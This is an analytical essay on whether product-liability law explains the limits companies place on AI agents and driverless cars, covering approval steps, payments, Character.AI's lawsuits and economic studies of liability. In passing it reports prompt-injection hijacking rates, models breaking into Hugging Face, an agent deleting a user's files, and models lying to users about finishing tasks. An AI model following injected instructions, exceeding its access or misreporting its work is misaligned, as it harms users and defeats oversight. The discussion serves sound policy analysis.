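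Mercedes's choice fits this account fairly well. MB.Drive Assist Pro drives in more places than Drive Pilot did, yet the driver is always responsible. But a system that relies on human supervision is also cheaper to build and easier to get past regulators, so it would be attractive even without the legal advantage. *Benavides* weakens that advantage because it shows that a jury may order the maker to pay damages even when the driver was mostly at fault.

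Waymo accepts the extra liability because removing the driver is worth far more in a taxi than in a private car. If a taxi works 60 hours a week and a driver costs $20 an hour, a driverless car saves about $62,000 a year, which would cover many claims. A private owner already drives for free, so the maker can charge her only for the convenience of not having to watch the road. The legal advantage of having a nominal driver therefore probably matters most in privately owned cars.

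Tesla divides responsibility the same way. It takes responsibility in its driverless taxis, where it collects the fares, and leaves customers to supervise the cars they own. However, its taxis operate only in selected areas, while its customers expect to drive almost anywhere. Tesla may require customers to supervise because its software can't yet drive safely on every road, rather than to avoid the cost of lawsuits over crashes.

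## What companies have held back in general-purpose agents

General-purpose agents have no agreed scale of autonomy like the one for cars, and no insurer publishes data on claims involving them. Anyone who wants to know their limits has to piece them together from release notes, help pages and system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new products. In late 2026, the leading consumer agents can browse, research and draft without approval, but most stop before making a payment.

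### What agents may do without asking

OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working between conversations. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) explains that a user connects apps such as email and a calendar, and sets rules for when the Dot may act alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a Dot acts. Whatever rules the user sets, she must approve every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet and give permission before a Dot fills in a saved password. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television's price has dropped $300 since the user bought it and checks the shop's price-match policy, but requests the refund only after she approves.

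Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026, proposes actions, and a second program called Sentinel allows them, blocks them or sends them to the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta requires approval for sensitive actions but not for low-risk ones the user has already authorised, because its executives worry that users who must approve everything will do so without thinking. Payments always need approval, and Stripe, whose wallet Muse uses, asks the user in the chat to approve the total of each purchase. Like a bank's authentication screen, this check can miss errors that don't change the total, such as a wrong date.

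xAI leaves more to the user. Its agent offers "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny", and the second option can save a rule for matching actions. xAI advises users to set explicit boundaries for purchases, deletions and legal terms, among other things. If the agent was working in the background and nobody answers a request, the request expires after about ten minutes.

Google and Anthropic have put similar limits on agents that control a browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), Google said its agent would ask before opening banking or medical sites, signing in with a saved password, paying or sending a message. Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether when it began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025. Either company may have changed these rules since. Anthropic's newer always-on assistant, Claude Duet, has been in a research preview since 21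 October, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026).

Coding agents have more freedom. Claude Code users can switch approvals off, and many experienced users do. OpenAI's Codex Cloud gives each task an isolated workspace, where the agent can keep working while the user's computer is asleep, according to the *ChatGPT release notes*. Isolation limits what a mistake can damage, so approving each step matters less. The victim of a mistake is also usually the customer, who can often restore an earlier version of the code.

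### Looser limits since 2025

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent that could use websites, in January 2025. Comparing it with Dots shows most clearly how far one company has moved.

| Task | Operator, January 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in to a website | The user takes over and types the password | Can fill in a saved password if the user approves |
| Paying | The user enters the card details and approves the order | Pays with a stored card after the user approves (US only) |
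| Email | Asks before sending | Drafts messages; the user's rules determine when it must check first |
| Banking | Refuses transactions | Can use data from connected accounts (US only) |
| Working unattended | Hands control back at sensitive steps | Continues between conversations |
| Who can use it | US subscribers paying $200 a month | Adult subscribers paying $20 a month, in most of the world |

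OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A company spokesperson told Sherwood News that the new agent still asked before buying anything and refused high-risk tasks such as banking. That September, ChatGPT users in the United States could buy single items from Etsy sellers by pressing a button, according to MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI let its agent continue working on websites after the user had signed in, though the agent still had to ask before completing a payment or reservation.

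OpenAI has also loosened its limits on health features. Since 14 September 2026, the default setting for new users who connect medical records to ChatGPT has let it use those records without asking each time. It must still ask before taking a sensitive step, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of its health users had already chosen this setting.

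The approval step for payments has remained in place through all these changes. OpenAI has even strengthened it, since Wallet requires a security check such as a fingerprint for each purchase. But the company intends to relax the step, and expects that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, type of purchase or time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

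### Telling liability from other causes

Four kinds of evidence could indicate that liability caused a limit.

1. **The company says so.** Companies have reasons to keep quiet, though. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety change to prove that the earlier product was defective, but she can use what executives said about the product's dangers. Silence is therefore weak evidence that liability played no part.
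2. **The limit follows a lawsuit or ruling.** This is easy to check but often misleading, because the accident behind a lawsuit also produces bad publicity and attracts regulators.
3. **The limit differs between countries whose liability laws differ.** The product is otherwise the same, so this comes closer to an experiment. The countries must not also differ in some other relevant law.
4. **The limit disappears when a business customer accepts the risk by contract.** Businesses may also get more autonomy because they have staff to supervise the agent. And a contract with the customer doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing.

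None of the six limits below passes all four tests, and three of them clearly pass none.

| Limit | Company blames liability | Followed suits or a ruling | Matches differences in liability law | Lifted for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each purchase | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Refusal of banking tasks in 2025 | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Dots withheld from European individuals until December 2026 | No | No | Poorly | Possibly |
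| Dots for adults only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Consumer health features not intended for diagnosis | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| No open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI | No | Yes | No | Not applicable |

### Payments and unreliable agents

OpenAI's Operator was already asking users to approve orders seven months before the Raine family sued the company, and no known lawsuit over an agent's purchases preceded that approval step. OpenAI also requires an approval check for every Wallet purchase in the United States, which has no equivalent to Europe's rule that customers authenticate most online payments.

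OpenAI's limits are the opposite of what one would expect from liability law. A developer faces little tort liability when its agent buys the wrong tickets and much more when its agent causes a bodily injury. Yet OpenAI requires approval for even a small purchase, while it has reduced how often its health feature asks for permission. The comparison isn't perfect, because using someone's medical records to answer a question is less dangerous than ordering their medicine. OpenAI's release notes from late June to October 2026 list no feature for ordering medicine, and caution about injuries might be one reason.

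Unreliability explains the early limits better than liability does. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested a version without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the agent made 13 mistakes with unwanted effects, five of them severe or hard to reverse. For example, it sent an email to the wrong person and set a medication reminder for the wrong date. At that rate, someone who gave the agent one task a day would see a serious mistake about every three weeks. OpenAI estimated that asking users for confirmation cut the risk by roughly 90%, so a company would want that step even if nobody could sue it.

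The other main risk in the system card was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page or in an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In Anthropic's first tests of Claude for Chrome, these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. An agent that can be hijacked that often shouldn't have unsupervised access to a bank account, no matter who would pay for the theft. Anthropic has since reported much lower rates for newer models, which helps explain why companies now let agents do more.

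When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misunderstood a request. The system can pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do.

Reputation is harder to assess. Axios notes that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, drew wide attention when she described how OpenClaw, an agent not made by Meta, had deleted files from her computer. A company launching its own agent would want to avoid similar stories. Techlicious, writing about Muse, also notes that the FTC fined Meta $5bn over privacy in 2019. A company with that history may add approval steps as much to win customers' trust as to avoid paying damages.

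Other businesses also restrict payments by agents. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, Steele reports, and JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from its customers' accounts. OpenAI built Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The card companies had their own reasons to want proof that a cardholder agreed to each purchase.

Liability may still influence how customers approve purchases. A fingerprint check tied to a particular purchase is good evidence against a customer who later disputes it, and OpenAI's plan for delegated purchases also includes "clear records of authorization."

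### Why Europeans waited for Dots

When OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, it excluded individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The exclusion superficially resembles the third kind of evidence, because the EU was about to make software developers strictly liable for injuries.

But the excluded countries don't have similar liability laws. Britain still uses its 1987 Act, which may not cover cloud software at all, and Switzerland isn't bound by the new directive. All these countries do have strict data-protection law, and a Dot reads its user's email, calendar and files. OpenAI has excluded nearly the same group from features with very different risks. One was Record & Replay, which learns a task by watching the user do it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. Another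 let people publish websites made with ChatGPT. Computer History, which logs what a user does in selected apps, launched on 13 August without the same countries and reached them a week later, much too soon for liability law to have changed.

OpenAI opened Dots to European subscribers on 2 December, a week before the new liability rules were due to apply. A company that feared those rules probably would not have chosen that week, unless it hoped to keep Dots under the old directive by releasing it in time. That plan would suit Dots poorly because the product changes often, and a substantial modification can bring it under the new rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the company had started with Pro subscribers because Dots need a lot of computing power and a small launch would help it learn how people use them. By December, OpenAI said, its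 models had become efficient enough to offer Dots on cheaper plans. This explains why subscribers to the $20 plan had to wait better than it explains the delay in Europe, where Pro subscribers already paid at least $100 a month.

OpenAI's launch note stated the European exclusion only for Pro, the plan for individuals. If businesses in Europe got Dots before individuals did, that would fit the fourth kind of evidence, since OpenAI can limit its liability to a business by contract more easily than its liability to a consumer. Data protection law could also explain the difference, because a business customer takes on many of the legal duties for the data it puts into the system. OpenAI withheld Record & Replay from European business users as well as individuals, which suggests that contracts weren't enough.

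Elsewhere, businesses often got autonomy later than consumers. Dots were off by default for large organisations at launch, then came on automatically on 18 November unless an administrator opted out. Wallet went first to individual subscribers. If the deciding factor were customers' willingness to accept risk by contract, one would expect OpenAI to start with businesses. But OpenAI may not need businesses to accept that risk, because its terms with American consumers already limit much of what those consumers could recover.

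### Age limits and professional advice

The limits on minors fit a liability explanation better. OpenAI restricts Dots and the use of connected health records to people aged 18 or over. On the day the Raines sued in August 2025, it announced plans for parental controls, which it released a month later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help pages now describe a separate version for teenagers and a system that estimates a user's age. The Raine family's lawyers can reasonably claim some credit for these changes, though OpenAI was also facing questions from the FTC and parents.

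Contract law is another reason to set a minimum age for users of agents that buy things. In most American states, minors can cancel most of their contracts, so a shop that sells to a 15-year-old's agent might have to take everything back.

Health and legal advice provide some support for the fourth test. OpenAI says its consumer health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and since October 2025 its usage policies have barred customers from providing tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. It sells separate products to clinicians, healthcare organisations and lawyers. The healthcare version can connect to Epic, a widely used patient-record system, so that staff can review the records they are authorised to see.

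A hospital that signs such a contract accepts responsibility for how its doctors use the product, which presumably makes OpenAI more comfortable selling it. But doctors are also more likely than patients to recognise a wrong dose, and regulators treat software for professionals differently. Even the clinicians' version has limits that liability to patients may not explain. Its apps for searching public medical data are read-only and have no access to patient charts.

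### Character.AI

Character.AI is the strongest evidence that lawsuits can make a company withdraw something it was already selling. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. Its users, many of them teenagers, talked to invented characters for as long as they liked. Investors valued the company at $1bn in 2023. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7bn to license the company's technology and rehired both founders.

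Megan Garcia sued that October over the death of her son. Two Texas families followed in December, and one of them alleged that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old it could understand why some children kill their parents. The company added warnings, a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline, and a separate model for teenagers with stricter filters, but it kept the service open to minors. One would expect these changes from a company that wanted to reduce its legal exposure without losing users.

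In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's case proceed. Three more families sued in September, and the FTC demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. On 28 October, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited their open-ended chats to two hours a day. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

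Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons for excluding minors, and didn't mention the lawsuits. But regulation doesn't fully explain the decision. California's law required break reminders and a procedure for users who talked about suicide, but it didn't require companies to exclude minors. The Senate bill would have, but it had only just been introduced. Character.AI therefore went further than any law in force required, about six weeks after the September lawsuits.

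The decision also cost the company fairly little, since it estimated that minors made up less than 10% of its users. If minors brought in $5m a year and settling a suit over a death cost $10m, one such suit every two years would cancel out that revenue, even before legal fees. The company kept offering open-ended chat to adults, who brought in far more money and led to far fewer lawsuits.

In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with the families in Garcia's case and four others. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company the same month. In October the company announced its bankruptcy, which Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

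The lawsuits probably contributed to Character.AI's collapse, but it is hard to tell how much, because the company had other problems that could have caused it. It had lost its founders two years earlier, had given up its youngest users, and competed with much larger companies whose general chatbots could also play characters.

Soon after the bankruptcy, states objected to including the conversations in a sale, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32m, which still needs the court's approval. When Character.AI announced the result, it said that the service would continue and that the buyer would receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The buyer may have wanted to avoid liability, or just a dispute with 42 states.

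Character.AI chose a type of bankruptcy sale that usually lets the buyer take the assets free of most old claims. Families who haven't yet been paid would then have to share the proceeds with other creditors, unless they can recover from Google. Shavell's model of this judgment-proof problem predicts that a company with few assets will take too little care, yet Character.AI withdrew its riskiest service almost a year before it went bankrupt. Besides the money they could lose in court, its managers presumably cared about keeping the company in business or protecting children.

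The Character.AI case, though strong, isn't about the kind of autonomy that matters for agents. The company's chatbots talked to people but did not buy things, send messages or change files for them. Character.AI limited who could use its product and for how long, rather than how much the product could do without a person's approval.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

A prospectus is one of the few documents in which a company has a legal reason to discuss its liability openly. In the passages that journalists have quoted from its prospectus, Anthropic warns that autonomous agents may do more harm and that contracts may not protect the company. None of these passages identifies an action that Anthropic prevents Claude from taking because of possible lawsuits. The closest is a statement that the FTC's investigation could lead to changes to Anthropic's models, but a regulator would be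 ordering those changes, so they wouldn't be a response to the cost of compensating victims.

One sentence in 93 pages of risks would prove little by itself, even if it predicted that claims would force Anthropic to redesign Claude. Better evidence would be an internal document showing that a company decided to remove a feature after estimating the cost of claims. Such documents usually become public only through lawsuits, and the cases against OpenAI might eventually produce some.

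### More lawsuits and more autonomy

OpenAI released increasingly autonomous agents in the same months that it faced the most lawsuits. It launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks, in July 2026, the month its models broke into Hugging Face, and Dots in September. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a judge to stop OpenAI and its rivals from developing new models, and OpenAI launched Wallet the next day. Less than three weeks later, it offered Dots to everyone on its $20 plan.

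This is strong evidence against the simple claim that more lawsuits lead companies to release less autonomous products. Liability may still have had some effect, since OpenAI might have released these products sooner, or without approval steps, if nobody could sue. The suits also mostly concern conversations, especially with vulnerable people, and OpenAI did change its chatbot for teenagers. An agent that reschedules meetings creates little legal risk of that kind.

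Competition gives companies a reason not to hold back. Faisal points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced always-on assistants within about six weeks of each other. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to decide what to buy. A company that waits for the law to become clear may lose those customers to competitors.

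The next test of liability's influence will come when OpenAI lets Dots make purchases that users have approved only in general terms. If it offers this in the United States, where the customer usually bears the loss, but keeps a check on every purchase in Europe, liability will be one plausible reason and Europe's authentication rule another. Comparing tasks within one country would reveal more. If OpenAI lets a Dot spend $200 on groceries without asking but makes it ask before ordering $20 of medicine, unreliability alone won't easily explain the difference unless Dots make more mistakes with medicine. The greater harm from a mistake with medicine could explain it, though, even if OpenAI has no fear of lawsuits.

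## Whether liability-driven restraint makes products safer

A company that holds back a feature for fear of lawsuits may prevent injuries, or it may only keep something useful from its customers. AI agents have no accident record long enough to show which happens more often. Older industries have such records, and economists have used them to measure how liability affects new products and, less often, safety.

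### Medical devices

Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability costs generally spent more on research. At the average level of liability costs, the effect was a 15% increase in research spending relative to sales. The effect turned negative only where those costs were very high. It was stronger for research on products than on production methods, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But more research doesn't always make products safer, and some other feature of risky industries could explain the pattern, because the study compared companies with each other rather than following them through a change in the law.

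Very high liability costs can reduce innovation, as happened with medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Big suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the failures had occurred. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of materials reduced patenting more than patients' fears did.

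DuPont's patenting didn't fall, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no role in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1bn a year, without subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused.

They expect AI to be vulnerable to the same problem. A company that licenses one model to thousands of businesses is in much the same position as DuPont. Suppose a start-up pays the company $200,000 a year to run a medicine-ordering agent, and the company expects $3m a year in claims from the agent's users. Refusing the start-up is cheaper than almost any safety improvement, but it doesn't make the model safer, and patients lose the agent even if it was safer than what they used before.

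A later study comes closer to measuring safety. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Competitors making the same type of device slowed down too, but less. Applications for other types of device didn't fall. The slowdown ended soon after the lawsuits, which lasted seven years on average. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by how often reports linked them to deaths and injuries.

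This is good evidence that liability can both delay and improve products, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing these devices throughout. General-purpose AI agents don't need comparable approval in the United States, so their safety would depend more on lawsuits.

### Light aircraft

American deliveries of small aircraft fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN (2024). Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes and Piper went bankrupt. The industry mainly blamed lawsuits, some of them over planes more than 40 years old. Congress responded with the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, which ended most claims against manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old.

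Five years later, Warwick reported that piston aircraft shipments had grown from just under 500 in 1994 to more than 1,500 a year, according to trade association figures. Congress's auditors called the act the "most significant contributor" to the manufacturers' recovery, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. But manufacturers had sold about 14,000 piston planes in 1978, and the act brought back only a small part of those sales, which suggests that liability was only part of the problem.

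The 18-year limit also provides an unusually clean test of how manufacturer liability affects accidents. When a plane turns 18, its manufacturer stops being liable for most accidents. The plane itself is no different from the day before, so any sudden change in accidents should come from the people who fly and maintain it. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the limit this way, and Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports that accidents became about 13.6% less likely after the manufacturer's liability ended. Pilots and owners apparently took more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

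This supports leaving some losses with users who can prevent them, as Herbosch suggests. But a pilot can inspect her plane and refuse to fly in fog, and she knows a mistake could kill her. Someone who asks an agent to reorder medicine knows much less about how the agent might fail, and its mistakes can also hurt people who never chose to use it. Congress allowed for this difference in aviation by letting people injured on the ground still sue over an old plane, as AVweb's *GARA* notes. The study also can't show whether manufacturers would design new planes less carefully without liability, because they remained liable for those planes for 18 years.

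### Accidental deaths

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, asked whether more people died in accidents after American states limited damages or made lawsuits harder to win. They studied accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding those involving motor vehicles, and linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer deaths overall. States that restricted product liability had 3.8% fewer deaths than they would otherwise have had. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors more affordable, or that people took more care.

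The product liability result is fragile. The 3.8% reduction vanished when Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state its own trend, to account for death rates that may have been rising or falling for reasons unrelated to the reforms. Their companion study, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), linked the reforms as a whole to about 7,500 more deaths, although product liability reform was again associated with fewer. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, also found fewer accidental deaths after a different reform, which limited how much a wrongdoer must pay for other people's share of the harm. They explain the drop in almost the opposite way, arguing that the reform made potential wrongdoers more careful.

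Rubin and Shepherd's underlying argument is that restraint can lead to deaths if the product prevents accidents, and it doesn't depend on these statistics. Suppose pharmacists get two orders in 10,000 wrong and an agent would get one wrong. Keeping the agent away from a million orders would cause 100 more errors. Waymo's record suggests that holding back driverless taxis can already cause harm in this way on some roads.

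### Whether the lawsuits are worth their cost

Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that product liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products. Their manufacturers already have reasons to make them safe, because customers punish bad products and regulators set standards. Many victims also have insurance. Polinsky and Shavell therefore see the benefits of liability as modest, compared with legal and administrative costs of roughly a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

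Goldberg and Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought Polinsky and Shavell had too little evidence that markets and regulators keep products safe without lawsuits, which sometimes expose dangers that both have missed. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on accidents and costs, because an injured person has a claim against whoever wronged her, and a payment from her own insurer doesn't settle that claim.

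For AI agents, the answer probably depends on the kind of mistake. Polinsky and Shavell's argument fits Case A quite well, because customers will soon hear about an agent that often buys the wrong tickets, and few $3,000 losses justify a lawsuit. It fits Case B less well, because one wrong dose in 10,000 orders is too rare for customers to notice, and an agent may change several times before anyone has counted its errors. In Case C the victim isn't a customer, so it can't punish the developer by shopping elsewhere.

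### How much protection approval gives

None of these studies measured anything like an approval step, the limit companies most often place on agents. Most recent figures on approval steps come from programming. In a 2026 article on Claude Code's "auto mode", Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the program's requests for permission. Many experienced users switch those requests off.

A 93% approval rate is possible even if people read every request. If only one request in 100 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user will approve the other 99. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be more useful, but no company seems to have published that figure for a consumer agent.

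A closer measurement comes from a 2025 randomised trial of automation bias in medicine, in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and involved no real patients. But all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to check its output, so an ordinary user approving an order for pills would probably do worse.

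Approval protects people only if the agent asks for it and the user has left the feature on and notices the mistake. Suppose an agent asks before 90% of harmful actions, users leave approval on for 60% of tasks, and they catch 60% of the mistakes they see. Approval would prevent about 32% of the harm (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6). OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut Operator's risk by roughly 90% could hold in practice only if users caught nearly every mistake. Users who turn approval off may still watch the agent and interrupt it, so turning it off could reduce protection by less than this calculation implies.

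### Limits that don't depend on attention

Other limits work even if nobody is reading.

| Limit | What happens when an agent tries to buy $3,000 of wrong tickets | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | The user can stop it if she notices the date | Depends on her attention |
| Maximum of $500 per purchase | The payment fails | The agent could still make many smaller mistakes |
| Budget of $500 a month | The payment fails, and no month's losses can exceed $500 | Blocks large purchases that she wants |
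| Free cancellation for 24 hours | She gets her money back if she notices in time | The seller has to offer it |

Making actions reversible is worthwhile mainly when it adds little expense. If refundable tickets cost 10% more, they would add $300 to each $3,000 order to avoid the ticket agent's expected loss of $3. Moving files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them adds almost no expense.

Restricting what an agent can reach may also make approval more effective. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that running Claude Code inside an isolated workspace cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. People are more likely to read requests when they see few of them. An agent that asked only before the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample would interrupt its user eight times in 1,000 actions, though it might fail to recognise some irreversible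 actions.

Liability can lead a company to choose the less safe of two limits. Suppose an agent causes $10 of expected harm per order. An approval screen would cut the harm to $7, and courts would make the company pay only 40% of that, or $2.80, because users approved the mistakes. A spending cap would cut the harm to $5, but the company would have to pay all of it. The company therefore prefers the screen, although the cap prevents more harm.

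The company could use both the cap and the screen, which would reduce the harm to $3.50 and its own share to $1.40. But if the cap costs $2 an order in lost sales, the company won't gain by adding it to the screen, because it saves only $1.40, even though the cap would prevent another $3.50 of harm. A rule that gave the company less credit for the user's click would change that result. The EU's directive is partly such a rule, because foreseeable carelessness doesn't excuse a defective design.

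### Testing as evidence for plaintiffs

A company can also respond to liability by learning less about its product, a problem Wendy Wagner described in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A plaintiff with cancer must normally prove that a particular chemical caused it. If the manufacturer never tested the chemical, the plaintiff may have no evidence, so the manufacturer can gain a legal advantage by not testing.

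Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to face the same temptation. A test that reveals a dangerous tendency may help a victim prove what caused her injury. It also shows that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Strict liability would only partly solve the problem, because a jury that sees evidence of bad behaviour may still award more. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI because the companies that build the most advanced models also employ most of the people able to investigate them.

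Research on medical devices provides some evidence that public information leads to lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept reports of harm from about 100 types of device in an unpublished database but put most other reports online. Galasso and Luo found that publishing such reports significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. A company that expects the same effect has a financial reason to keep its incident reports private.

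But testing can also help a company in court. In *Raine*, OpenAI relies in its answer to the complaint on the tests it ran before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, so too little testing can become evidence against a company. The threat of lawsuits also hasn't stopped all disclosure. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 report by the evaluator METR. Developers admitted to METR that their models had lied to users about finishing tasks.

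Companies are most tempted not to test when victims are unlikely to discover a flaw for themselves. Suppose a $1m test has an even chance of finding a flaw that would cause $10m of harm, and fixing the flaw would cost $4m. If the company doesn't test, victims have only a 20% chance of proving their case, so it expects to pay $1m in damages. If it tests and fixes any flaw, it expects to spend $3m. Not testing saves the company $2m, although testing and fixing the flaw would prevent an average of $5m of harm.

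Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer harms someone and hasn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the problem, or hasn't hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, the company's directors could be personally liable for that failure. These penalties would help, but they apply only if a victim wins. In the example, total damages would have to exceed $30m, three times the harm, before testing became the cheaper choice.

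Another solution is to protect some disclosures from use in court, as American aviation law already does. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a damages suit, though they can use the facts its investigators establish. Similarly, an AI developer could give a safety agency an incident analysis that plaintiffs couldn't use as evidence. Such protection would have to leave the agent's logs and other original records available to victims. Otherwise, a company could hide them by attaching them to a report.

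Mandatory testing avoids the problem more directly, because the company can no longer save money by choosing not to test. It may still design tests that it expects to pass, so Ramakrishnan wants government officials or independent firms to check its testing. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish how they handle certain catastrophic risks, but a company can publish a procedure without testing whether it works.

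### Weil's case for strict liability

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Weil argues that advanced AI needs strict liability, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much worse ones. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would usually work better, and responds in detail to Weil's case for strict liability.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree first about what courts can call careless. Weil argues that negligence covers failing to take precautions but not the decision to build or release a dangerous system. If nobody knows how to prevent a model's harmful behaviour, a victim can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company could be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer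 that had defended itself by claiming a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive for a single reckless release, since jurors would have little sympathy for a company that knew it couldn't control its product. Weil's is better for gradual increases in use, which courts seldom treat as carelessness.

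Weil and Ramakrishnan's dispute over benefits that the developer can't charge for is harder to settle. If answering a question about safe doses prevents $2 of harm on average, causes $1, and earns the developer nothing extra, a strictly liable developer would have its model refuse to answer. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise beneficial AI, as Shavell recommends for beneficial activities generally. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change this decision. Even with a $1bn grant, the developer would still save $1 by refusing. The government would have to subsidise particular answers, which seems unworkable.

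That objection is weaker for agents that carry out paid tasks. If a user pays $5 to have an agent book a trip, the price already reflects much of the benefit, so making the developer pay for the harm is less likely to stop useful bookings.

A narrower version of strict liability would cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts have generally refused to apply the existing rule for dangerous activities to people who merely sell dangerous things. Ramakrishnan also doubts that anyone could clearly define which abilities count. An AI system that attacks power stations by itself would presumably qualify, but it isn't obvious whether one that finds flaws in complicated software should. He thinks judges would ask how risky each ability was and whether its release was justified, as they already do in negligence cases.

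### Disasters that would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan's last main objection is that the judgment-proof problem is worse under strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer with $5bn faces a 2% risk of causing $200bn of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The expected losses below follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss under strict liability | Cost plus expected loss | Expected harm to everyone |
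|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $200m |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme because it costs the developer least overall. Under negligence, if courts consider the advanced programme reasonable, the developer pays $50m for it and owes no damages, so it upgrades. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these numbers that incentive isn't enough. Even if the developer knew that courts would require the comprehensive programme, it would save $140m by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence therefore improves on strict liability only if courts require less than the comprehensive programme, which is the safest option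 and the best for society.

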